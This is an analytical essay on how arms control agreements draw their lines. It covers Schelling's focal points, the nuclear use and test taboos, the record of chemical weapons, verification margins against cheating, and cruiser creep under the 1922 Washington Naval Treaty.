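# Focal points, bright lines and salami tactics in arms control definitions

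## What a line in an arms control agreement has to do

In an arms control agreement, states that are often hostile to each other agree to refrain from making, keeping, testing or using some kind of weapon, each on the understanding that the others will do the same. The agreement needs a line between what the parties may and may not do. Drawing it is partly technical work, since the words or numbers have to fit the weapon. But rival governments, watching each other from a distance and without much trust, also have to recognise it as the same line.

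A definition has to work at three stages of an agreement. At the start, officials, generals and weapons laboratories have to learn from it what they must give up, and pass the rule on to people who never saw the negotiation. While the agreement runs, each party has to judge whether the others are keeping it, which is called verification. When a party breaks it, the others have to know that a response is due and be fairly sure that everyone else knows it too. The American economist Thomas Schelling (1980) touched on all of these requirements when he wrote about limits in war in *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960). He granted that a limit should make violations easy to recognise and be easy to enforce on one's own commanders, but he put more weight on the breach itself. He thought it had to be "an overt and dramatic act", so that neither side could pretend the old limit still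 stood.

A limit can be clear but hard to verify or enforce. With a cap of 1,000 missiles, the general who has to obey it knows exactly what it means. But a rival who cannot see into the silos cannot check compliance, and even a rival who counted 1,001 might not think one extra missile was worth a crisis.

### Three ways to draw the line

An all-or-none line forbids a kind of thing or act, whatever its size. The standard example is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Gungor (2026), in *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*, describes it as meant to prohibit all nuclear detonations. A government cannot excuse a test under such a treaty by saying the bomb was small.

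A measured limit permits amounts below a point on a scale and forbids amounts above it. *Good news* (Lendon, 2026) mentions a treaty, due to expire on 5 February 2026, that capped the number of deployable nuclear weapons the United States and Russia could each have. Neither country had to give up nuclear weapons to comply. In January 2026 Russia still had more than 4,300 and the United States about 3,700.

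Negotiators can also leave the key term undefined. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 reserves the Moon for "peaceful purposes" but doesn't define "peaceful", so governments can sign whether they take the word to mean "non-military" or "non-aggressive". Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity when it is deliberate. It makes a treaty easier to sign but postpones the argument about what the signatories have promised.

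A line can be all-or-none however much or little it covers. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts, banned nuclear tests above ground, underwater and in space. It covered explosions of every size in those places but did not apply underground, and the nuclear powers went on testing there and developing new weapons. Newspapers use "red line" for any limit, all-or-none or measured, when somebody has said that crossing it will bring a response.

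### Focal points

Much of the argument over which kind of line to choose goes back to a set of puzzles that Schelling put to a few dozen people. In the best known, you have to meet somebody in New York City, but you have not agreed on a place and cannot communicate. You know only that the other person has the same instructions. An absolute majority of respondents chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. A follow-up question gave the date of the meeting and asked for the exact minute. Nearly all the respondents chose noon, out of 1,440 possible minutes.

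The other puzzles gave similar results. When he asked people to name heads or tails and match a partner, 36 said heads and 6 said tails. When he asked for any positive number, two-fifths wrote 1. When he asked people to divide $100 into two piles exactly as an unseen partner would, 36 out of 41 split it evenly.

Schelling used the term "focal point" for an option that parties expect each other to choose because it stands out, even when they cannot agree on it in words. For example, two people who have to meet without arranging a time choose noon over twenty to twelve. Noon is no better as a meeting time, but each person expects the other to choose it because they think the other expects it of them.

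What stands out depends on who is looking. In *Thomas Schelling*, a February 2005 interview, Aaron Steelman asked Schelling how people had answered the New York question. Schelling explained that many of them were students at Yale in the 1950s, when most male students in New England attended men's colleges and most female students women's colleges. Couples met in New York, every train went to Grand Central, and so people waited for their dates at the information desk there. By 2005 the station was still there, but couples no longer met that way, and Schelling's students almost never gave that answer.

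A focal point also has to be the only one of its kind. The idea came to Schelling on a drive across the country with two friends, after they lost one another in San Antonio. They spent an afternoon separately working out where they would meet if it happened again, and all three chose the main post office. They reasoned that every city had to have a main post office and could have only one, and they were also already collecting letters from their mothers there. Schelling's map experiments supported this. He gave people a map with a single house and many crossroads and asked them to find a partner. The eleven who went to the house all met, while the four who went to a crossroads each went to a different one.

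Unlike friends trying to find each other in San Antonio, hostile governments have conflicting interests. Schelling also tried puzzles with this kind of conflict. In one, two commanders each wanted as much of a map as they could get, but both would lose if their troops collided or left a gap between them. Each had to draw his line without knowing the other's. Most players on both sides drew it exactly along the river. Among those who drew it elsewhere, only one of 56 possible pairings would have avoided a clash. The river could serve as the line even if it divided the map unfairly, because the commander on the worse side still did better by accepting it than by guessing at a fairer one.

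These were small tests on what Schelling himself called an unscientific sample. The American Economic Association has described a later experiment in which focal points had mixed success once the players' interests conflicted. Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* also criticizes the model behind the puzzles for assuming that all parties are rational, which they may not be in war.

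Schelling argued that diplomats need a focal point even though they can talk, because talk alone does not end a negotiation. There is usually a range of terms that each side would accept rather than have no agreement, and each side knows this about the other, so any proposal inside the range invites a push for a little more. The haggling stops at a point from which neither side expects the other to retreat. He observed that this point is often suspiciously simple. Governments considered many formulas for sharing the costs of UNRRA, the relief agency of the 1940s, and ended with a flat 1 per cent of gross national product. The Americans also preferred that formula, which probably helped. Negotiators of several oil-royalty agreements in the Middle East quickly settled on a fifty-fifty split.

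A number other than zero can also be a focal point if it is round enough or has a precedent behind it, which matters for measured limits. But extra details can easily make a number less prominent. In one of Schelling's puzzles, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to share a tax bill of $25 without consulting each other, and most people chose $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most people chose equal shares instead. He noted that a negotiator who dislikes the obvious outcome can deliberately obscure it by finding several definitions for every term.

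### A game with eleven limits

A simple game shows how much a focal point can be worth. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the mechanism.

Suppose two parties must each write down a limit, a whole number from 0 to 10, without conferring. Both gain if they write the same number, and otherwise neither gets anything. If no number stands out and both pick at random, whatever one party writes, the other has one chance in eleven (about 9%) of writing it too.

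Now suppose that 0 stands out. Each party picks it with probability 0.8 and spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over the other ten numbers, or 0.02 each. The chance that both pick 0 is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The chance that they match on some other number is 10 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.004. The total chance of a match is about 64%, seven times the random rate, although the parties have exchanged no messages and the rewards are unchanged.

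The pattern also reinforces itself. A party that expects the other to behave this way has an 80% chance of matching if it writes 0 and a 2% chance if it writes anything else, so it has good reason to write 0 every time, even if it would have preferred 4.

Changing the assumptions shows how the advantage disappears:

| How the parties choose | Chance of a match |
|---|---|
| Both at random | 9% |
| Both favour 0 (probability 0.8) | 64% |
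| Both are torn between 0 and 5 (0.4 each) | 32% |
| One favours 0, the other favours 10 (0.8 each) | 4% |

A rival focal point halves the success rate, so parties find it harder to coordinate on a map with many crossroads. In the last row, they do worse than chance because each is confident that its own number is the obvious one. Two governments with different histories could easily be in the same position.

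Schelling proposed a version of this game about nuclear weapons. Each player separately writes down a limit on their use, in as much detail as they like. The limit can specify size, targets or who may fire first, and "no limits" and "no nuclear weapons at all" are both allowed. Players who write the same thing win a prize. He predicted that players who wrote simple, all-or-none limits would match others, and that the rest would have few matches or none. He gave no results and did not claim that the exercise would prove which limits are stable.

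In a matching game, neither party has any reason to move once they have matched, but in arms control each may still gain by cheating or by salami tactics, advancing in steps too small to provoke a response. A focal point helps the parties find a common line, but keeping them behind it is a further problem.

### Two nuclear lines

The "nuclear line" that writers on arms control often cite as the model of a lasting limit is actually two lines, one against using nuclear weapons in war and the other against exploding them in tests. The two have very different records.

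The line against using nuclear weapons has held since the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling's Nobel Prize lecture (2005), treats it as largely a tacit convention. An expectation grew among governments, without needing a signed agreement, that nuclear weapons are different and will stay unused. Some of those governments did not want this expectation. In the 1950s the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, called the distinction between nuclear and other weapons false and looked for ways to break it down, but it outlasted his efforts. Schelling remarked that tacit conventions can be harder to destroy than explicit ones because they exist in people's minds rather than on paper that can be torn up.

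The line against nuclear testing is a treaty rule that states negotiated in stages. The partial ban of 1963 did not cover underground tests, and the comprehensive ban of 1996 extended the prohibition to them. The 1996 treaty had 179 ratifications by the start of September 2026, but it has still not entered into force and so has no legal effect as a worldwide ban. To enter into force, it must be ratified by 44 particular states. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), nine of them were missing at the start of September 2026, including the United States, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Russia had ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023.

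Lendon reports that states have largely kept to the terms of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, with North Korea the exception. North Korea carried out the most recent test by any country, on 3 September 2017. In January 2026 the time since that test became the longest period without a nuclear explosion since the first one in July 1945. But that period was only a little over eight years, after more than 2,000 test explosions, and late in 2025 both Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin threatened to start testing again.

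A state can therefore test nuclear weapons without using them in war. North Korea has tested six nuclear devices and used none in war. A test can also be harder for other states to detect than an attack. The Korea Times notes that Trump has accused Russia and China of carrying out tests, which both deny. It is hard to imagine a similar dispute over whether a state had dropped a nuclear bomb on a city. Eighty years of non-use are therefore weak evidence that a test ban will hold, and even weaker evidence that a written limit on another technology will hold if breaches are hard to see.

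A treaty rule and a tacit convention can cover the same act. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed the use of chemical agents in war. In a passage from *Arms and Influence* reproduced in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling denied that the protocol alone explained why the armies of the Second World War did not use their gas. He argued that it gave them an agreement they could keep if they chose, and that fear of retaliation in kind enforced it.

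He saw a similar connection between the line against nuclear testing and the line against nuclear use. In his Nobel lecture, he said the test ban treaty is "nominally only about testing", but nearly 200 ratifications would add greatly to the convention against using nuclear weapons. He thought this was the most powerful argument for the treaty, which the United States Senate rejected in 1999, and said he had never heard anyone on either side of the debate make it.

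## The case for all-or-none lines

The best-known argument for all-or-none lines comes from Schelling's work on limited war. He asked how two countries already at war could settle on any rule. They have no formal negotiations and little trust, and they may not get a second chance if they misread each other. He concluded that such enemies can share a limit only if it marks a difference in kind. Both can observe "no gas" or "no nuclear weapons", but they are unlikely to arrive separately at the same permitted amount.

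### No room for fine print

In wartime, governments bargain mostly through what they do. An army that halts at a river is proposing the river as a limit, and the enemy accepts by staying on its own bank. The proposal has to be simple, because the enemy must work it out from the pattern of the fighting. Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that "anything that can't go without saying can't go into the understanding".

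Schelling's main example was poison gas, which the armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War had in quantity and did not use against each other. He listed some compromises they might have tried instead, which were to use gas only against soldiers, only in defence, only when a shell or vehicle carried it, or only after a warning. He allowed that some of these rules made sense, and that many might have favoured neither side. But "some gas" raises questions that "no gas" avoids about how much, where and in what circumstances, and the two sides would have had to reach the same answers without communicating. He also thought they might get only one try, since a failed attempt at a partial limit could leave them with no limit.

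In a passage that Isegoria reprints from the 1966 book, he put similar questions about nuclear weapons. If a country may use ten, why not eleven, or a hundred? If it may use them on troops in the field, how close to a village can they fall? If it makes an exception for one uniquely important target, such as the bridge over the Yalu River between China and North Korea, somebody will find a second that is almost as important, and then a third. The eleventh bomb does about as much harm as the tenth, so a government that accepted the tenth will struggle to explain why it is going to war over the eleventh.

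An army can also enforce a simple rule on itself more easily than a complex one. A commander who wants no gas used can keep the shells locked up, but one who allows gas on some targets depends on every gunner to identify them correctly in the middle of a battle. Schelling made the same point about territory, that a pilot can see a river or a coastline but can easily miss an arbitrary line on his map.

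Schelling argued that a government might keep to the line even when crossing it would help win the war, because nobody knows where the next line is. Once one side breaks the existing rule, the two sides may not find another in time to stop the war from spreading, and he thought a government might accept a limited defeat rather than take that risk. The lack of good alternatives therefore strengthens an all-or-none line.

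By 1960 the United States had nuclear depth charges, nuclear rockets for air combat and warheads small enough for ground troops. Schelling thought this variety of small weapons made a partial limit harder to agree on tacitly, because the new weapons filled in the scale and left no focal point on it.

Schelling found the same pattern in limits that had nothing to do with explosives. The United States gave the French equipment for their war in Indochina but sent no combat troops. In his Nobel lecture, he remarked that a single company of American infantry in Israel would look like a greater act of participation than $5 billion worth of fuel and spare parts. He also described Chinese aircraft in the Korean War that flew from Manchuria but touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets. This kept to the rule that raids came from North Korea, and the Americans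 did not bomb the bases in China.

### Why a small nuclear weapon still counts as nuclear

By the end of the 1950s, engineers could build nuclear weapons with less explosive force than the largest conventional bombs. By contrast, the American "Mike" test of November 1952 released 10.4 megatons, more than 500 times the yield of the Nagasaki bomb, according to Watts's *Nuclear-Conventional Firebreaks and the Nuclear Taboo* (2013). The word "nuclear" therefore covers weapons whose yields differ far more from one another than the smallest differ from conventional bombs. Some military planners concluded that the nuclear taboo should apply only to large weapons, and they saw a small warhead delivered accurately onto a battlefield as a form of artillery.

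Schelling accepted their account of what the weapons did but rejected the conclusion. Limits in war depend on what each side expects of the other, and he saw no reason why those expectations should be based on explosive force. He compared the nuclear line to the border between Iran and the Soviet Union, where the land a hundred miles to the north was much like the land a hundred miles to the south. No law obliged the Soviet government to treat a shallow incursion as a new kind of war. But it would have had good reason to do so, because if it ignored the first mile, it would have no obvious place further on to start objecting.

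He gave a similar answer to people who asked why nobody bans bows and arrows, which also kill and maim. Armies expect each other to use bows and arrows whenever it suits them, but they have come to expect each other not to use nuclear weapons even when it would.

Such an expectation can sustain itself. If every government believes that a war becomes much more dangerous after the first nuclear explosion, each will hesitate to cause that explosion, even if the belief started as a superstition. The expectation can also strengthen with time. In *Nuclear Weapons and Limited Warfare*, written at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Reinhardt (1964) observed that the bomb's impact on people's minds had grown since 1945, whereas the impact of other new weapons had faded. The physical effects of the Hiroshima explosion had not changed, so they alone cannot account for this growth.

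The physical facts still matter. Watts traces the sense that nuclear weapons are special to their destructiveness, and it is hard to believe that the same taboo would have formed if every one of them had been the size of a hand grenade. Even a small nuclear weapon gives off radiation, which a conventional bomb does not. Schelling allowed for this, writing that a limit usually has to correspond to some real difference that makes it stand out. People draw the line at that difference, and their expectations then extend the limit to weapons that would not have inspired it on their own.

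### The attempt to make nuclear weapons ordinary

If the line consists of expectations, a government that dislikes it can try to change them. The Eisenhower administration made the most determined attempt.

The argument began with Korea, where negotiators had set aside 28 square miles around Kaesong for armistice talks and the Communist side was using the zone to mass troops and supplies. Watts recounts that at a National Security Council meeting on 11 February 1953, Eisenhower said the United States should consider using tactical atomic weapons there. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unwise to raise the idea with allies, and Eisenhower agreed. Dulles attacked the "false distinction" at the same meeting. Watts finds Dulles's position somewhat plausible for its time, because only the United States could then carry out a nuclear attack across an ocean.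 The Soviet Union had no bomber that could reach the American mainland and return until late 1955.

Schelling traced the rest of the campaign using a history by McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson. In October 1953 Dulles told his colleagues that they had to find a way to remove the taboo. A few weeks later Eisenhower approved a policy paper under which the United States would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". At a closed NATO meeting in the spring of 1954, the United States maintained that these weapons had in fact become conventional. In March 1955 China was threatening Quemoy, a small Nationalist-held island off the Chinese mainland. Asked about nuclear weapons, Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else".

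Bundy judged Eisenhower's bullet remark to be more exhortation than policy, and Schelling agreed. Officials do not usually have to announce every year that artillery shells are available for use, so the repeated announcements about nuclear weapons suggested that they were seen as different. Schelling also took Eisenhower's willingness to negotiate a halt to nuclear testing as evidence that the president felt this difference even while denying it.

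The administration had chances to act on its words. In 1954, when Vietnamese forces besieged a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, American officials discussed using three small atomic bombs to save it. Bundy suggested that Dulles and Admiral Arthur Radford, Bradley's successor, also wanted to make atomic bombs internationally acceptable. Quemoy offered an even better opportunity. The United States conspicuously shipped nuclear artillery to Taiwan, and firing it on an invasion fleet at sea would have been purely defensive, with no civilians nearby. Schelling thought that Eisenhower might have authorised this and that European allies might have approved. The line against nuclear use survived the 1950s partly because it was hard to break down and partly because China did not invade, so the ideal occasion for breaking it never arose.

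The next two administrations took the opposite view. In September 1964 Johnson declared that there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon. For "19 peril-filled years", he said, no nation had used the atom against another, and to do so now would be "a political decision of the highest order". The count of years particularly impressed Schelling. Johnson was treating them as an investment that any use would destroy, so every further year added to what would be lost by breaking the tradition.

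Johnson's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, backed this up with spending. From 1962 he had pressed for larger conventional forces in Europe so that NATO could fight without nuclear weapons. Soviet officials denied throughout the 1960s that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, but their government spent heavily on aircraft able to drop conventional bombs there. Those aircraft would have been useless in a war that was bound to become nuclear. Schelling regarded this as real arms control that the Soviet Union refused to acknowledge.

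Schelling also warns in the lecture that people can deliberately undermine all-or-none lines. An official who expects a line to become inconvenient can break it early, when little is at stake, so that it no longer restricts later choices. Schelling had described ways to do this long before. In 1966 he wrote that if the United States had wanted to be free to use nuclear weapons in later conflicts, it would have had a strong case for using them in Korea even without any military need. In 1960 he suggested that a government could use "nuclear dynamite" early and often to move earth in poor countries, or set off real nuclear explosions there to train friendly troops to survive them.

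An all-or-none line is easy to recognise because a single act crosses it. This is also a problem for the theory, because an opponent of the line may need only one well-chosen act to set a precedent against it.

### The neutron bomb and peaceful explosions

Strategists called the gap between conventional and nuclear weapons a "firebreak", after the strip of cleared ground that stops a forest fire. Much of the later argument was about devices that might narrow the gap by making nuclear explosions look harmless or useful.

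The neutron bomb is a small thermonuclear weapon that kills with radiation at distances where its blast and heat are fairly moderate. Its promoters advertised that it would spare buildings. Opponents thought its mildness made it dangerous, because commanders would be tempted to use it where they would never have used another nuclear weapon, and bigger ones could follow by small steps. Schelling called this argument surely valid, whether or not it deserved to be decisive. Carter deferred production in 1978, but the Reagan administration went on to build neutron warheads and store them in the United States. Schelling therefore overstated the success of the protests during the Carter administration when he said they had left the bomb on the drawing board, though they did help to keep the warheads out of Europe.

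Engineers also proposed using nuclear explosions in peacetime to blast new river beds in northern Russia, a bypass canal for the Nile, and harbours in developing countries. Critics answered that such projects would get the world used to nuclear explosions and weaken the feeling that they were inherently evil. In the 1970s another group proposed to generate clean electricity by detonating tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns and using the steam. Schelling saw American arms controllers and energy analysts unanimously reject the idea without giving reasons, as if the objection were too obvious to state.

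However, the United States set off more than two dozen of these explosions in its programme for civil uses, the Soviet Union set off more than a hundred, and India called its first nuclear test, in 1974, a peaceful one. It is hard to find evidence that they weakened the line against using nuclear weapons in war, perhaps because they were too remote from any battlefield to change what soldiers expected of each other. The firebreak withstood more blurring than Schelling's argument would suggest. The explosions did more damage by helping nuclear weapons spread, since a country that learns to make a peaceful nuclear explosive has also learned most of what it needs to make a bomb.

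### If there is only one stopping place

Another criticism is that if everyone believes a nuclear war has no stopping place, they may fight it as though it had none once the line is breached. In the pages that Isegoria reprints, Schelling wrote that the expectation of rapid escalation could itself make escalation more likely. He also took seriously McNamara's 1962 proposal that both sides might deliberately spare each other's cities even in a major nuclear war. McNamara rejected the idea that restraint belongs only to small wars and that the next step up must be unlimited destruction.

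Herman Kahn, another American strategist, held a similar view. Watts notes that Kahn saw further firebreaks inside a nuclear war, such as "no homeland attacks" and "no attacks on cities". These are also all-or-none lines, but they are based on targets rather than weapons. Kahn's examples therefore count against having a single line, but they don't support a limit on the number or size of the bombs.

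Brodie, in *Escalation and Nuclear Option*, disagreed with Schelling more directly. He suggested that using tactical nuclear weapons, or threatening to, may often check the expansion of a war rather than promote it. If he was right, a strict rule of non-use takes away a means of halting an invasion early. No war has tested his claim, or the opposite claim that the first use of a small nuclear weapon would lead to the use of larger ones.

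Some governments may share Brodie's view. Watts wrote in 2013 that Russian doctrine included using a few very-low-yield weapons to "de-escalate" a conventional war. He judged that firebreaks were narrowing in Russia, Pakistan, India, Iran and possibly China, and that someone was increasingly likely to use a nuclear weapon within ten or twenty years. Nobody has done so in the thirteen years since, but the twenty years are not yet over.

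### Where "no gas" failed

Schelling relied heavily on the absence of gas warfare in the Second World War, although Japanese forces did use gas in China. An anonymous reader's comment beneath Isegoria's excerpts offers a more mundane explanation for the restraint in Europe. Gas shells worked only in the right weather and mainly inconvenienced an enemy who had masks, so artillery commanders preferred more high explosive. The comment cites little, but the point is reasonable. If gas was not much use, a simple rule against it explains less of the restraint.

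The record in other wars is worse. Italy had ratified the Geneva Protocol when its aircraft sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopian troops and civilians in 1935 and 1936. The League of Nations, which had imposed economic sanctions over the invasion, lifted them once Italy had won. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s. United Nations investigators confirmed the use of chemical weapons in 1984, but Iraq kept using them until 1988. In Syria, sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus in August 2013. The government denied responsibility but agreed, under threat of American air strikes, to give up its chemical weapons. According to international investigators, it used sarin again in 2017.

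In each case the victims could not retaliate in kind, or not on a similar scale. This fits Schelling's view that fear of retaliation enforced the restraint on gas, but it also suggests that the simplicity of "no gas" explains less of that restraint. Simplicity may help two well-armed enemies find the same rule, and it gives outsiders a clear breach to condemn. It did not protect people who had no gas of their own and no ally willing to act for them. Whether the nuclear line also depends on fear of retaliation is a separate dispute, with different evidence.

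Syria also shows that an outside power can turn an all-or-none rule into a rule about quantity by how it responds. In 2012 President Obama said that his red line was seeing "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons moved or used. By June 2013 his administration had concluded that the Syrian government had used them several times on a small scale, killing perhaps 100 to 150 people, and it responded by promising the rebels more support. It threatened air strikes only after the much larger attack in August. Although the law still banned any use of gas, for those few months the United States was prepared to enforce something closer to a limit on how much was used.

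The Vietnam War raised the question of which chemical agents the Geneva Protocol covered. American troops used tear gas to drive fighters out of tunnels and bunkers, and American aircraft sprayed herbicides over forests and crops. The United States had not yet ratified the protocol, and its officials argued that it did not cover such agents. They pointed out that police used tear gas on crowds at home. Most governments disagreed, and in 1969 the United Nations General Assembly declared that the protocol covered all chemical agents of war, including those that harm plants. The United States voted against the declaration. When it ratified the protocol in 1975, it renounced the first use of herbicides and tear gas in war, with exceptions. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 settled much of the argument over tear gas by forbidding it as a method of warfare while allowing police to use it.

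"No gas" is a less clear rule than Schelling suggested. It settles how much gas is allowed but not what counts as gas, and a government can exploit that ambiguity by choosing a mild chemical. "No nuclear weapons" is clearer in this respect because a warhead normally either is or is not a nuclear explosive, and armies have no borderline case comparable to tear gas.

The history of gas is evidence that one violation need not destroy an all-or-none line permanently. Schelling feared that the inhibition on nuclear weapons might disappear with their first use in a limited war, and in 2005 he still said that nobody could know whether the tradition would have recovered from such a use. The line against gas did recover, at least in part. European armies gassed each other on a huge scale in the First World War, and Italy used gas again in Ethiopia, but the same powers refrained from using it against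 each other in the Second World War. A nuclear breach would be a far greater shock, and the line might not recover as it did with gas.

### Rules written before the war

Some of the rules that armies followed in the Second World War were very detailed. The Geneva code specified how to treat prisoners, how to declare a city open, and how to mark the roof of a hospital. Schelling thought that the warring countries had followed it to a remarkable extent. That is largely true of the western front, but Germany let millions of Soviet prisoners die.

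His explanation was that there was only one such code. Diplomats had worked out the details in peacetime, and the warring governments had no time to renegotiate them, so they could either accept the existing text or do without. He thought they might have found it harder to settle on a code if there had been several rivals. The 38th parallel in Korea was a convenient line for a similar reason. It is one number among many on a continuous scale, but it was already on everybody's map.

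Both examples narrow his case. Detail is a serious handicap when enemies have to guess at a rule in the middle of a war, but arms control negotiators have months or years to choose a number, define how to count, and publish the result. His argument shows why they should not expect hostile governments to find such a number by themselves, but it does not show that those governments would be unable to keep to one they had already agreed on in writing.

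## The case for measured limits

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to numerical limits only after an all-or-nothing proposal had failed. On 14 June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed eliminating nuclear weapons and entrusting all development and use of atomic energy to an international authority. SIPRI's *Verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, recounts that the two governments' first important argument was over how the controls would relate to that goal, rather than how much inspection was needed. Baruch wanted the controls in place before the United States gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs eliminated first. By 1972, when the two governments signed their first limits on missiles, they had tens of thousands of warheads between them.

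The case for measured limits begins with the parties' failure to agree on "no nuclear weapons," the simplest possible line.

### What negotiators can do with a number

Negotiators can set a numerical limit at the point where danger begins, even if there is no natural break there. For most of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both worried that one of them might acquire enough accurate warheads to destroy most of the other's missiles on the ground. A force that can do this differs only in degree from one that can't. Similar reasoning lies behind the 150-kiloton cap on underground nuclear tests, limits on uranium enrichment and proposals to regulate AI models by their training compute.

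A conspicuous line may be in the wrong place. A ban on test explosions makes it harder to develop new designs but does not limit how many warheads a country can build from designs it already has. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but its arsenal has grown from 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Even if the American accusations of secret Chinese tests are right, China could have added those warheads without testing. The Heritage Foundation's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, a conservative critique, argued that the treaty promised sweeping disarmament that it could not deliver.

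Numbers also give negotiators something to trade. The 1972 agreement let the Soviet Union keep more missile launchers than the United States, which had more bombers and had started putting several warheads on each missile. In July 2009, early in the talks on the New START treaty, Presidents Obama and Medvedev announced that each country's warhead limit would fall between 1,500 and 1,675, and its limit on missiles and bombers between 500 and 1,100. The negotiators settled on 1,550 and 700. Neither figure is a focal point in Schelling's sense, and nobody working alone would have guessed them. The two delegations reached them because they could talk for months and offer concessions on one number in return for concessions on another.

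Once a treaty sets a numerical limit, later negotiators can lower it. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* traces the American and Russian warhead limit from 6,000 under the START treaty of 1991 to 2,200 under the Moscow treaty of 2002 and then to 1,550 under New START.

Numerical limits require many detailed definitions. Ifft, in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, notes with approval that the START treaty had 124, since the parties have to agree on what they are counting before anyone can check the count. Some of the definitions are also compromises. New START counts each heavy bomber as carrying one warhead, although a bomber can carry many more, so a country exactly at the limit of 1,550 could have well over 1,550 warheads available for use.

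### How much cheating matters

Schelling's objection to a cap was that nobody would start a crisis over one missile too many. Defenders of measured limits agree, but they think a sensible treaty should not require anyone to. They judge a violation by whether it is militarily significant, meaning large enough to change what either side could do in a war or a crisis. Paul Nitze, who had negotiated for the Reagan administration, told the Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if the United States could detect a violation of that size in time to respond and deny the other side any benefit. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, had defended an earlier treaty in much the same terms, though his administration called such verification "adequate" rather than "effective".

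In the preface to the 1985 study, SIPRI stated the problem behind both words, which is that total certainty is unobtainable, so governments have to decide what scale of evasion would matter. In *Verification and risk in arms control*, Meyer (1984) attacked the view that a treaty must be fully verifiable to be in the national interest. He proposed comparing the threat from undetected cheating with the threat from a rival under no limits. A treaty that might let a rival hide 50 warheads could still be worthwhile if the rival would otherwise build 500 openly. Lewis Dunn, a former American arms control official, took a similar view in a 1990 article subtitled "Living with Uncertainty".

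The idea has also entered American law. When the Senate approved New START, it required an annual report on how the treaty was working. In each report, the U.S. State Department (2025) had to detail each side's reductions and assess whether a strategic imbalance existed that endangered national security.

Critics think the standard excuses too much. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, from the 1980s, rejected the assumption that Soviet violations had been insignificant. Its most serious examples were a new missile, the SS-25, and the installation of missile-tracking radars. The Soviet government maintained that the SS-25 was a permitted update of an older missile. Meyer's argument leaves room for such disputes, because he held that the criteria for adequate verification change with the political environment. A breach that looks trivial when relations are good can therefore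 look intolerable when they are bad.

### A cap with a margin

Weissenberger's *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (1991) applied formal decision analysis to choices about such treaties. A much simpler calculation, with invented figures, shows how the parts of the standard fit together.

Suppose two rivals each agree to deploy no more than 1,550 warheads. Each has 300 missiles that could carry more warheads than they do. Military planners judge that an excess of fewer than 300 warheads would make no difference in a war, so the margin is 300 warheads. One side then cheats by adding 20 warheads a month, two on each of ten missiles. Once a month the other side's inspectors choose a missile at random and count its warheads.

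In the first month 10 of the 300 missiles are overloaded, so the inspectors have one chance in thirty of choosing one of them. In the second month they have two chances in thirty, and in the third month three. The chance that the cheating is still undetected after three months is 29/30 × 28/30 × 27/30, or about 81%. Continuing in the same way gives these results:

| Months of cheating | Extra warheads | Chance that inspectors have found an overloaded missile |
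|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 19% |
| 6 | 120 | 53% |
| 9 | 180 | 82% |
| 12 | 240 | 95% |
| 15 | 300 | 99% |

The inspectors will almost certainly discover the cheating before the excess reaches 300, but their government also needs time to respond. If loading extra warheads of its own from storage takes six months, the inspectors have to discover the cheating by the ninth month, and they have an 82% chance of doing so.

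Inspectors will probably miss a small breach. If a cheater spreads ten extra warheads across five missiles and then stops, the inspectors have only an 18% chance of finding one of those missiles in a year. A defender of the standard can accept that, because ten warheads are a thirtieth of the margin.

Fast cheating is a bigger problem. A country that adds 50 warheads a month uses up the 300-warhead margin in six months, so a rival that needs six months to respond would have to detect the buildup on the first day. Stopping inspections also makes slow cheating dangerous. If intelligence agencies needed two years to notice without inspectors, a country adding 20 warheads a month would have 480 extra before the other side began to react.

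The whole calculation depends on the margin, which no inspector can measure. A planner who thought that 50 extra warheads mattered would find the same treaty unsafe within three months. The calculation also assumes that a government will act once it knows of a violation, and governments often have not done so. Ifft writes that effective responses to violations have probably been the weakest part of verification regimes.

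### The 10,000-ton cruiser

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set numerical limits and had no inspectors. Five powers (Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy) capped their total battleship tonnage, with Japan allowed three tons for every five of Britain's or America's. They also agreed that no cruiser should exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than eight inches. They measured tonnage with the ship ready for sea but without fuel, and each navy reported its own figures.

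The 10,000-ton cruiser limit soon became a target. Most existing cruisers were smaller, but no admiral wanted a new one weaker than the treaty allowed, so all five navies started building ships of about that size. The first American ones came out several hundred tons too light because their designers had been overcautious. Japan's Myōkō class came out too heavy, at about 11,000 tons, and Italy's Zara class was well over that, so the excess was roughly 10 to 20 per cent. When the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* had to put in at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, the British worked out that she was over the limit but did not make a crisis of it.

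Schelling would have predicted this kind of creep. Each extra plate of armour was too small to quarrel over, but together they made the ships better protected than the treaty was meant to allow. The powers did tighten the rules, and in 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit their numbers of these cruisers.

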